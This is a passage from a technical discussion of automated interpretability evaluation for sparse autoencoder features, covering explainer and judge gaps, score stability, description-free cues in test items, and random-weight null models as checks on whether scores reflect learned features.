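A feature finder can even create complexity. Zhang and Wang give the example of an SAE that represents colour with several latents, each of which fires only when colour comes up in a particular context. Each latent then needs a longer description than "colour", but the SAE introduced the extra conditions.

They found a similar pair of latents in an SAE for Pythia 160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fire on the same token. But adding either latent's direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to predict the same next word, "aim", in most of the prompts they tried.

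### What each cause predicts

Changing one part of the pipeline should affect the score differently depending on why it is low. The table shows the effects expected when the test items stay the same as far as possible.

| Cause of the misleading or low score | Better judge, same description | Better explainer, same budget | Larger budget | Different feature finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description is good enough (ceiling gap) | No change | No change | No change | Rises if the new features are easier to describe |
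| The budget is too small (length gap) | No change | No change | Rises if the explainer uses the room | Rises if the new features are simpler |
| The explainer missed the best description (explainer gap) | No change | Rises | Little change | No clear prediction |
| The judge misapplies the description (positive judge gap) | Rises | Rises only if the new wording is easier to apply | May fall, as there is more to misapply | No clear prediction |
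| The judge benefits from shortcuts (negative judge gap) | No clear prediction | Little change | Little change | Little change if the shortcuts remain |
| The model doesn't use the features | Tells us nothing about this cause | Tells us nothing about this cause | Tells us nothing about this cause | The features change, but the score could go either way |

Each of these predictions covers one cause, but in practice the causes interact. A better explainer may not raise the score if the judge is too weak to apply its descriptions, so the lack of a gain doesn't prove that the old explainer was good enough.

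Zhang and Wang's results show that replacing only the explainer or only the judge can be misleading. They used two explainers and two judges on six SAEs to compare the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation against the rest. With Mistral 7B in both roles, that quarter scored 11.3 points lower. The difference shrank to 3.3 points when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced only the explainer, and to 4.0 points when it replaced only the judge.

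With both tools replaced, the dominant latents were 18.8 points behind, though they would have been about 4 points ahead if these effects added up. Someone who had upgraded only one tool would probably have attributed most of the difference to method failure, while someone who had upgraded both would have concluded the opposite.

### Why both explanations can be true

A bigger model's features may be more complex, which would be a good reason to expect the tools to fail more often on them too. Suppose the invented numbers above are averages for a large model, and the same explainer, judge and budget give the following results for a small one.

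| | Small model | Large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling gap | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Length gap | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Explainer gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Judge gap | 0.03 | 0.15 | +0.12 |
| Observed score | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 |

The explainer and judge gaps account for 0.22 of the 0.30 fall, even though neither tool changed. This 0.22 is method failure, because perfect tools would have recovered it and left a fall of only 0.08. The large model's features are also harder, which is why tools that worked well on the small model's features did worse on the large model's.

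Some evidence suggests that harder targets demand more of an explainer. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested whether language models can work out a numerical concept from labelled examples. Their success correlated strongly and negatively with the concept's Boolean complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest logical formula for it. An explainer has a similar job, but must also put the concept into words.

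Puri and colleagues found what may be the same effect in a single subject model, Gemma 2 2B. When they moved from an SAE with about 16,000 latents to one with about 65,000, the average clarity of Neuronpedia's descriptions fell from 0.43 to 0.29. They suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, and that the explainer has trouble capturing the finer distinctions. Their own, better descriptions scored higher on both SAEs but still fell, from 0.57 to 0.46. (Detection scores in SAEBench mostly moved the other way, rising with dictionary size, so the effect may depend on how much precision the test requires.)

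To divide a real fall into these parts, one needs a crossed experiment that varies the subject model, the explainer and the judge independently.

### Three meanings of "hard"

The claim that a feature is hard to interpret could mean that it is hard to put into words, that people have trouble recognising it, or that it has no pattern. These properties affect different gaps.

A feature is hard to put into words if people can learn to recognise it from examples but no short description captures it. This mainly produces a length gap. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) argues that such a feature should still count as interpretable, and tests this with the intruder test on sets of five texts. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and only one latent in seven scored below 30%.

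Sometimes the only problem is a missing word. One of Mu and Andreas's neurons detects vertical rails. Their list of concepts didn't include vertical rails, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random collection. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts that models have and people don't. A new word can shorten a description, but readers first have to learn what it means.

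Other features are easy to describe but hard to recognise. For example, a latent might fire on multiples of 7. Most people who saw it fire on 343, 1,001 and 5,418 would miss the pattern and probably fail the intruder test. But "multiples of 7" is a complete description, and a judge that can divide would get a perfect score with it. If the explainer also misses the pattern, the low score is due to the explainer gap.

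A feature can also be hard in both ways. Bills and colleagues raise the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people neither understand nor have a word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers have done little to identify such concepts.

Finally, a feature may have no pattern, meaning that nothing much simpler than the network's own computation predicts when it will fire on new text. This is a ceiling gap, and better descriptions can't close it. Showing that a feature has no pattern is very difficult. A low description score and a failed intruder test aren't enough, because the latent for multiples of 7 would produce both until someone tried dividing the numbers by 7.

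## Checking the test items and the stability of the score

Before working out how much of a fall in scores comes from the features and how much from the tools, one has to establish that the fall is real. The gap between two subject models may be no larger than the gap between two runs on the same model. The score may also depend mostly on how the test items were built and little on the description.

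### How large a difference has to be

An average score depends on which features are sampled. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a network designed to have interpretable neurons, reports scores for 100 neurons per network, each tested on 20 texts. An ordinary network scored 0.565 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.61), and a wider one scored 0.605 (0.55 to 0.65). These intervals overlap too much for the difference to be read as a trend. The new design scored 0.866, far above both intervals.

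Intervals of that width imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 between neurons. If s is this standard deviation, and one samples n features from each of two models, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a difference d to be twice its standard error, one needs

n = 8s²/d²

With s = 0.25 and d = 0.03, that is about 560 features per model. Adding test texts helps much less, because random variation in 20 yes-or-no answers accounts for at most a fifth of the variance between neurons.

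A score averaged over enough features can vary very little between runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench's detection test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new random seed each time. The mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004, so two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable.

But this covers only the noise from scoring the same SAE again. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each, and the differences in detection score between variants couldn't be distinguished from the variation between seeds and between stages of training. A comparison of two subject models with one SAE each therefore includes random variation between training runs, which rescoring the same SAEs can't measure.

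### What moves the score when the features stay the same

In a July 2026 paper, Van der Ben and colleagues looked at individual features as well as averages. They varied the pipeline for latents from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times as large. They used four corpora, five random draws of example texts, two explainers and three rewordings of each description. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

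Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²(features) / [σ²(features) + σ²(noise)]

Noise here means whatever changes when one scores the same feature again. If scores vary across features with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new draw shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the shifts also have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as unreliable.

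An estimated ICC can be negative when scores for the same feature vary more than scores for different features. This happened with simulation and purity across random draws. Scores were more stable across rewordings of the description. When Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases, the ICC was 0.86 for simulation, 0.82 for detection and 0.65 for purity, but only 0.24 for fuzzing. One likely reason for the low fuzzing ICC is that average fuzzing scores in this study were below 0.58, close to chance, which leaves few real differences between features to reproduce.

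A variance decomposition treats each score as an overall mean plus separate shifts for the feature, the corpus, the draw and so on, then estimates how much each kind of shift varies. The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent.

| Subject and metric | Corpus | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
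| Pythia 160M, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia 160M, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia 160M, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus 8B, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus 8B, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus 8B, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus 8B, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100% without an entry for the features, so the random draw's 50% is half of the variance due to these five choices, not half of all the variance. Architecture, which many papers use these scores to compare, peaks at 15% and is otherwise at most 3%. The estimates are rough because they rest on only three architectures and two explainers.

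The averages behind the decomposition are more surprising. These are the mean scores in each of the five draws:

| Draw | Pythia simulation | Apertus simulation | Pythia detection | Apertus detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

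Each figure averages well over 100 latents, so if chance acted on each latent separately, the simulation averages should differ by a few hundredths. Instead they range from −0.12 to 0.52, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. The cause must be something that all latents in a draw shared, perhaps the order or make-up of the test sets. The printed prompt probably made the scores less stable, because it asks the judge for one number per text, although the paper defines simulation token by token, and a correlation over so few numbers is unreliable.

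Comparisons between model sizes should use the same draws for every subject. When Pythia and Apertus are scored on the same draw, their simulation scores differ by less than 0.07. But scoring Pythia with draw 3 and Apertus with draw 5 would show a fall of 0.65, and swapping the draws would show a rise of 0.58. Detection is much less sensitive to the choice of draws, as Apertus scores between 0.007 and 0.030 lower than Pythia for every pairing.

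Whether a score rises or falls from Pythia to Apertus can also depend on the choice of SAE. With the BatchTopK design, the simulation score falls from 0.68 to 0.51, while the detection score rises from 0.66 to 0.70. With the Matryoshka design, simulation rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and detection falls from 0.68 to 0.62. The Apertus dictionaries are also three to four times as large, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of model size.

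Corpus effects need more care because they may reflect real specialisation in a feature rather than noise, as Van der Ben and colleagues caution. One Pythia latent got a description about bacteria and infections on general text and one about computer viruses on code, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. Both descriptions may be right about part of what the latent does. Another latent's description was about products and services on general text, where it scored 0.81, and about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, where it scored 0.44.

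Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired on general text, only 215 fired on the Wikipedia sample. Using one corpus for every subject is necessary, but the choice of corpus affects which latents fire. A mostly English corpus may offer little evidence about the German or Romansh features of a model like Apertus.

### Scoring well without the description

Even a perfectly stable score can measure the wrong thing. Chen points out that a cue present in every version of a pipeline adds no variance, so a study of variance can't detect it. He scores the test items with rules based only on how the items were built, not on the description or the words of the text. One of these is the rule mentioned earlier that counts marked tokens.

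The number of marked tokens is a cue because Neuronpedia's code sets it differently for activating and silent texts in its fuzzing items. In an activating text, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. In a silent text, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating text, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold.

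Suppose a latent's activations in a text are 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero elsewhere. Only the first token gets a mark, although three are active. If this text is typical, every text where the latent is inactive gets three marks, so the rule "answer yes unless there are three marks" is always right.

In the stored runs for GPT-2 small, silent texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts have 1.9. This difference is how the count rule reaches 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the judges. A version of the rule that doesn't need n and uses only the unlabelled marks in a run still reached 0.902 on 500 further latents, compared with 0.844 for the stored judges. The same comparison on Gemma 2 2B had only 27 runs and was inconclusive.

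Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of activating texts peak on the ninth token. The code resets its random seed before it marks tokens in non-activating texts, so the marks fall in the same positions each time and almost never on the ninth token. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" therefore scores 0.979.

Simulation has the same weakness on these windows. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest, without any knowledge of the latent, gives an average correlation of 0.732.

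The current version of EleutherAI's code no longer centres its windows by default, but it marks the same fixed position in every silent text. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. SAEBench's detection items have no marks, so such rules can't be applied to them.

**Sequence order.** With the top-and-random sampling of OpenAI's simulation sets, a prediction can correlate with the activations just by being high on some texts and low on others, even if it is the same for every token within a text. The best possible prediction of this kind uses each text's true average activation. With aₛₜ for the activation on token t of text s, āₛ for the text's average, nₛ for its length and ā for the overall average, its correlation is η, where

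η² = Σₛ nₛ(āₛ − ā)² / Σₛₜ (aₛₜ − ā)²

Chen calls this the sequence-mean oracle. Over 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL it averages 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator, using the descriptions, averages 0.160. The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the true activations. A usable version relies on the files listing the five top-activating texts first. It predicts 1 for those five and 0 for the rest, scores 0.227, and does better than GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons.

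GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it can't have exploited it. Some of this credit is also legitimate, because an accurate description identifies the kind of text in which the neuron fires. But a pooled correlation combines identifying the right kind of text with picking out the right tokens, so Chen recommends reporting the correlation within texts separately.

### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes a reporting rule. Let S be the highest score that any of a chosen set of description-free rules gets on the test items. The judge's score counts as evidence about the description only if

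score with the real description > S, and score with a shuffled description ≤ S

A shuffled description belongs to a different feature. If the judge still does well with it, the score comes from something other than how well the description fits the feature.

The stored fuzzing judges fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. These items therefore can't show whether the score came from the descriptions, and better items are needed. The judges may still have used the descriptions, because a judge could apply every one carefully and still score below a rule with a nearly perfect cue.

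Chen did this for simulation by cutting 64-token windows at random positions, so the peak could fall anywhere. The middle-token prediction's score dropped to 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Both models clearly used the descriptions, although on the original snippets both had scored below the middle-token prediction.

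Shuffling is a lenient test because another feature's description is usually wildly wrong. A judge that detects such errors may still miss a description that is somewhat too broad. The sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues are stricter. One test adds wrong labels and the other removes correct ones, and many common evaluations fail at least one of them.

Several of Chen's own results reduce this concern. He gave each silent text the marks of an activating text of the same length, which lowered the scores of the count and centre rules to 0.499 and 0.494. If the judge had been relying on the marks, its score should have dropped too. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main stored judges, changed by −0.001. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer available for this test. It had accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. This suggests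 that it may have used the centre cue, but such texts may also be harder to judge.

Chen also did not find that the cues put features in the wrong order. Jev's scores for 49 latents on the original snippets and on the random windows had a rank correlation of 0.732. However, Chen's test for harmful reordering has never been shown to work on real data. When he planted a centre cue, it raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so the test had nothing to detect. Published orderings may well be right, but absolute scores on items with these cues are weak evidence about the descriptions.

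### How the items can create or hide a size trend

Comparisons between subject models depend on score levels, which these artefacts change. Window length is the clearest example. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs use 17-token windows for GPT-2 small and 127-token windows for Gemma 2 2B. When Chen varied length and centring separately, Jev's simulation scores were 0.084 higher with 17 tokens than with 64, while centring made almost no difference (−0.006). If window length had the same effect in a comparison of two models whose features were equally easy to describe, the model with longer windows would appear 0.084 worse, which would be enough to hide a real improvement of that size.

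Cues can have a similar effect when they are stronger for one model than for the other. The centre rule scores 0.979 on the GPT-2 items but 0.552 on the Gemma items, because the longer windows aren't centred. Suppose a judge follows this cue on one item in ten and otherwise applies the descriptions with an accuracy of 0.80 for both models. It would score 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.979 = 0.818 on GPT-2 and 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.552 = 0.775 on Gemma. The fall of 0.043 would come entirely from the difference in the cue, not from the features.

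The number of active tokens determines the strength of the mark-count cue. For Gemma 2 9B, silent texts get an average of 7.1 marks with a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 4.1 with one of 131,000. The count rule scores 0.953 with the smaller dictionary and 0.925 with the larger. Across five dictionaries for three models, its score ranges from 0.925 to 0.969, a wider spread than many published differences between SAEs. But when dictionary size is fixed at 16,000, the rule scores 0.957 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.953 on 9B. The risk here comes less from model size than from the larger dictionaries usually used with bigger models.

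In the one case where Chen could check a published difference, the cue wasn't responsible. Paulo and colleagues had reported fuzzing scores of 0.76 for the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary and 0.73 for the smaller. The cue runs the other way, so a judge that followed it would have narrowed the gap. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004 with Llama as the judge. (Llama didn't reproduce the published ordering with either set of marks, so this says little about which dictionary is better.)

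The recorded activations can be wrong too. Many models expect a special token at the start of the input. When Chen left it out for GPT-2 small, his activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when he included it. If a pipeline handled this token correctly for one subject model but not for another, the second would get a low score even if its descriptions were good.

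### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

1. Recompute some activations and compare them with the stored ones. Then give every subject the same corpora, window length, number of texts and marking procedure, and record how many features drop out for lack of examples.
2. Run the description-free rules on each subject's items, which needs no language model. If their scores are high, or differ between subjects by about as much as the judge's do, rebuild the items with random window positions and matched marks.
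3. Score shuffled descriptions for every subject. They should score near chance in all of them. If the large model's real descriptions are only slightly better than its shuffled ones, the problem may lie with the descriptions, the judge or the features, but the items have at least given them a fair test.
4. Repeat the scoring over at least five draws, using the same draws for every subject. Compute the difference between subjects within each draw, and the ICC if the scores of individual features matter.
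5. Put an interval around the difference, based on the spread between features and between draws. If it excludes zero, train each subject's SAE again from other seeds and see whether the difference remains.

If the drop in the score disappears at step 2, it was caused by faulty test items, which is a failure of the method. A drop that disappears at step 4 or 5 needs no explanation unless it reappears in a larger sample.

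## Checking that the features belong to the model

If the test items are sound and the large model still scores lower than the small one, the SAE or other feature finder may have worked better on one model than on the other. The choice of feature finder can matter more than the choice of model. In the four-model comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, SAE fuzzing scores differed by at most 5.9 points between models. Replacing the SAE with a skip transcoder raised the score by 4.1 to 11.8 points, depending on the model.

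One way to test a feature finder is to run it on a null model, a comparison system with the learned structure removed, such as a network with random weights. If features from the random network score as well as features from the trained network, the score is not evidence that the trained network learned its features.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test across a range of sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 latents per SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B both write and judge the descriptions. Their main score was the AUC for fuzzing. Each model came in five versions:

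| Version | Token vectors at the input | Other weights | Does a token always get the same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random | Yes |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random | Yes |
| Initial weights | As before training | As before training | Yes |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence | Learned | No |

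The re-randomised versions replace each trained weight matrix with new weights drawn with the same mean and variance, which keeps the overall scale of the weights.

In Pythia 6.9B, results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

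A random network with 6.9 billion parameters has learned nothing, and neither has one with 70 million, so the larger network's higher score must come from something other than clearer learned concepts. The same cause could raise the scores of trained networks. Depth plays some part in the pattern. Scores fell from early to late layers in the 70M, 160M and 410M models but showed no overall fall in the 1B model, which would raise the 1B model's average.

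### Token features and token entropy

Random networks can score well because each token enters the network as a fixed vector. Random layers transform this vector, but the result still depends on the token, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "trainers" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues list such a latent from Pythia 6.9B's initial weights. In the noise control, a token has no fixed vector, and the score collapses even though the weights are trained.

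A single layer without a nonlinearity preserves sparse structure in its input. If an activation is a sparse mix of directions, x = Dz + noise, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + noise, which has the same sparse coefficients z but new directions. Experiments on artificial data suggested that random layers with a nonlinearity may also make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

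Trained networks have many token features too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAEs organise around the most common short token sequences, and that 76% of the latents it examined were activated by at least one single token.

The written description can make such a latent sound more complex than it is. One latent from a fully re-randomised network fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as firing on nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

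To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Let p(v) be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v, counted over the examples used to write the description. The token entropy is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08.

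Average entropy distinguished the trained networks from the random ones, which the interpretability score had failed to do. In the trained networks, it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It tended to be lower in the random networks, whose features did not become more complex with depth.

High entropy isn't a good sign by itself, because the noise control, whose latents fire on many tokens for no describable reason, had the highest entropy of all. The clearest difference between the trained and random networks appeared when Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score for individual latents of Pythia 6.9B. In random networks, latents that fired on more kinds of token generally had worse scores. The trained network also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fired on many different tokens but whose descriptions still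 predicted when they would fire.

Entropy also misses some learned features. A latent that fires on "charge" only in legal contexts has entropy near 0, although the network must use context to tell accusing someone from charging a phone. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and don't treat it as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Planted features and partly frozen dictionaries

An SAE can also fail to find features that are really there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these planted features. A few features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models. (Planting known functions can also test explainers, but here it tests only the SAE.)

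They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and measured the quality of the copy by explained variance:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is the average over the data. All four types reached about 0.71, which would normally pass as a reasonable copy. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

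The planted features were active independently of each other, which is unrealistic, and TopK showed no such advantage on real activations. The experiment also can't show how missing features affect interpretability scores, because there is no text to describe, as Chanin points out for a similar artificial dataset. Still, if larger models have a longer tail of rare features, SAEs could miss a larger share of them as models grow, while reconstructing activations equally well. The score would then cover a less representative sample of the larger models' features.

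Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In the best-performing version, each decoder direction, which the SAE uses to build its copy of the activations, had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Latents from this SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. The score was accuracy on equal numbers of activating and silent texts, so chance was 0.5.

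They calculate that there is practically no chance that this constraint would let any latent point exactly at a given real feature. However, each latent can still move a long way towards one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

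The interpretability score also depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was trained without restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The score is therefore sensitive to random firing patterns, but it is very weak evidence about the decoder directions. A score difference of 0.03 between model sizes is no larger than the difference between an ordinary dictionary and one whose directions stayed mostly random.

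### Dictionary width and training

Heap and colleagues guess that scores rose with model size because the dictionaries grew. They used 64 latents per dimension, which gives about 33,000 latents for the 70M model and 262,000 for the 6.9B model. Each latent in a larger dictionary has to account for less of the input, so it can be more specific, which makes it easier to say which texts activate it. Karvonen and colleagues did find higher scores for wider dictionaries on the same model, as did *CE-Bench*.

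Their own checks don't support the guess very well, though. The metrics stayed stable when they varied the dictionary size for Pythia 160M from 16 to 128 latents per dimension, the same eightfold range. For Pythia 1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension scored similarly to the standard SAE on interpretability. But the smaller SAE also had only four active latents per token instead of 32, and the greater sparsity may have made up for the smaller dictionary.

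Layer width is another possible cause. Random vectors are closer to perpendicular in a wider space, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.044 in the 70M model's 512 dimensions and 0.016 in the 6.9B model's 4,096. Tokens would therefore be easier to tell apart in the larger network, even without training. Width may still have an influence when single neurons are studied instead of SAE latents. In *Sparse Transformer*, neurons in a third ordinary network scored 0.667, higher than those in the two narrower networks mentioned earlier.

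Wider dictionaries can also make features worse in ways that the usual scores miss. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) measured how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They gave 15 activating texts to GPT-4.1-mini, without a description of the latent, and had it write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

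The new texts were good imitations. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the texts that did activate it. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents that were too rare or that stopped firing on shortened text. This removed 51% of latents from the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% from the million-latent ones, so the two averages cover different shares of the SAEs' latents.

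A latent can have low sensitivity and still get a high interpretability score. In one SAE with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 fired on no more than half of the new texts that fit their descriptions. If a latent fires on only half of all texts about watermelons, the description "watermelons" is too broad. Detection tests rarely catch this error when the texts on which the latent doesn't fire are chosen at random. Widening the dictionary can therefore raise scores on easy test items and lower them on hard ones.

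One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra because algebra has its own latent.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes another way extra latents can be wasted. Some features may be circles, for example, rather than single directions, with different positions on the circle representing different values. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents or with dozens, each firing on a small arc, and every extra latent slightly improves the reconstruction.

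In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features found by an SAE with N latents grows only as

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only 6.3 times as many features. In a more extreme simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million. If this happened in the larger dictionaries used for larger models, the average score would increasingly depend on how easy it is to describe small pieces of common features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Their SAEs stopped dividing up artificial features when those features varied in strength as well as position, which may be more realistic.

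Too little training can lower an SAE's scores. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia 1B on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, scores dropped slightly in the earliest layers and much more in later ones. Increasing the tokens from 100 million to 1 billion made little difference in the two smaller models where they tried it. If larger dictionaries need more training, giving every model the same number of tokens puts the larger models at a disadvantage. Plotting each model's score against training tokens shows whether the score has levelled off.

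### The score above a null model

Many of these influences also affect a random network of the same size. For each model size, one can therefore train a second SAE on a randomised copy of the network and compute

excess = score of the trained network − score of the null model

The null model should have the same architecture, dictionary size, sparsity, number of training tokens and corpus as the trained one, and it should go through the same explainer, judge and test procedure. Anything that raises or lowers both models' scores by the same amount then cancels out.

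The following invented numbers show how this can change the interpretation of a trend:

| Case | Small model: trained / null | Large model: trained / null | Change in score | Change in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.57 | −0.08 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.65 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.79 | +0.07 | −0.10 |

In case A, the score falls just as much for random networks, which have learned nothing, so the likely cause is something the random and trained networks share, such as the dictionary or the test items. In case B, the tools handle the random network's features equally well at both sizes, and the score falls only for what training has added. The larger model's learned features may be more complex, or the explainer and judge may fail on anything harder than a token feature. In case C, the score rises, but most of the rise has nothing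 to do with learning, much as Heap and colleagues found.

The subtraction has two limitations. Scores close to 1 have little room to differ, so it helps to also report the excess as a share of the gap between the null score and 1. In case C, this share falls from 34% (0.13/0.38) to 14% (0.03/0.21). A weak judge may also misjudge complex features more than simple ones, in which case the subtraction doesn't cancel its errors. Comparing trained and random latents with similar token entropy would reduce this problem.

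Comparing the excess between two model sizes also takes more data, because it involves four averages instead of two. If the spread between features is the same for all four, the required number of features per network doubles, from about 560 to about 1,110 in the earlier example.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends null models for interpretability research in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper points out that different null models test different things. For example, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything else tests whether the structure was already in the embeddings, while using a partly trained checkpoint tests what the rest of training added.

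With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. Some interpretability methods can use a null model with almost no extra compute, but here every random network needs its own SAE, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Whether a high score on a random network is an error

A high score on a random network may be correct. The latent for "trainers" does fire on "trainers", so a judge that predicts this should score highly. But the score does not show that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network may carry out a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully.

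There is some direct evidence that the structure comes from the text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Pythia 70M before and after training and found statistical regularities of the corpus in the network's activations both times. Training did not make the activations more predictable. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A language concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, but a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, so a random network may not pass it on in a form that an SAE can find.

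If the random network's structure is real, subtracting its score also removes credit for real structure in the trained network. Trained models need to represent tokens too, and a description of a token latent correctly describes part of the model. The raw score is therefore a better measure of how well the tools can describe a model's features, while the excess over the random network's score is better for comparing what models of different sizes have learned.

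Another result seems to count against this defence of random networks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar direction, and unstable if no more than 5% did. In the trained network, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In a random GPT-2, latents could still get high detection scores, but far fewer were stable. One might expect SAEs that recover real structure from the random network to find the same structure every time.

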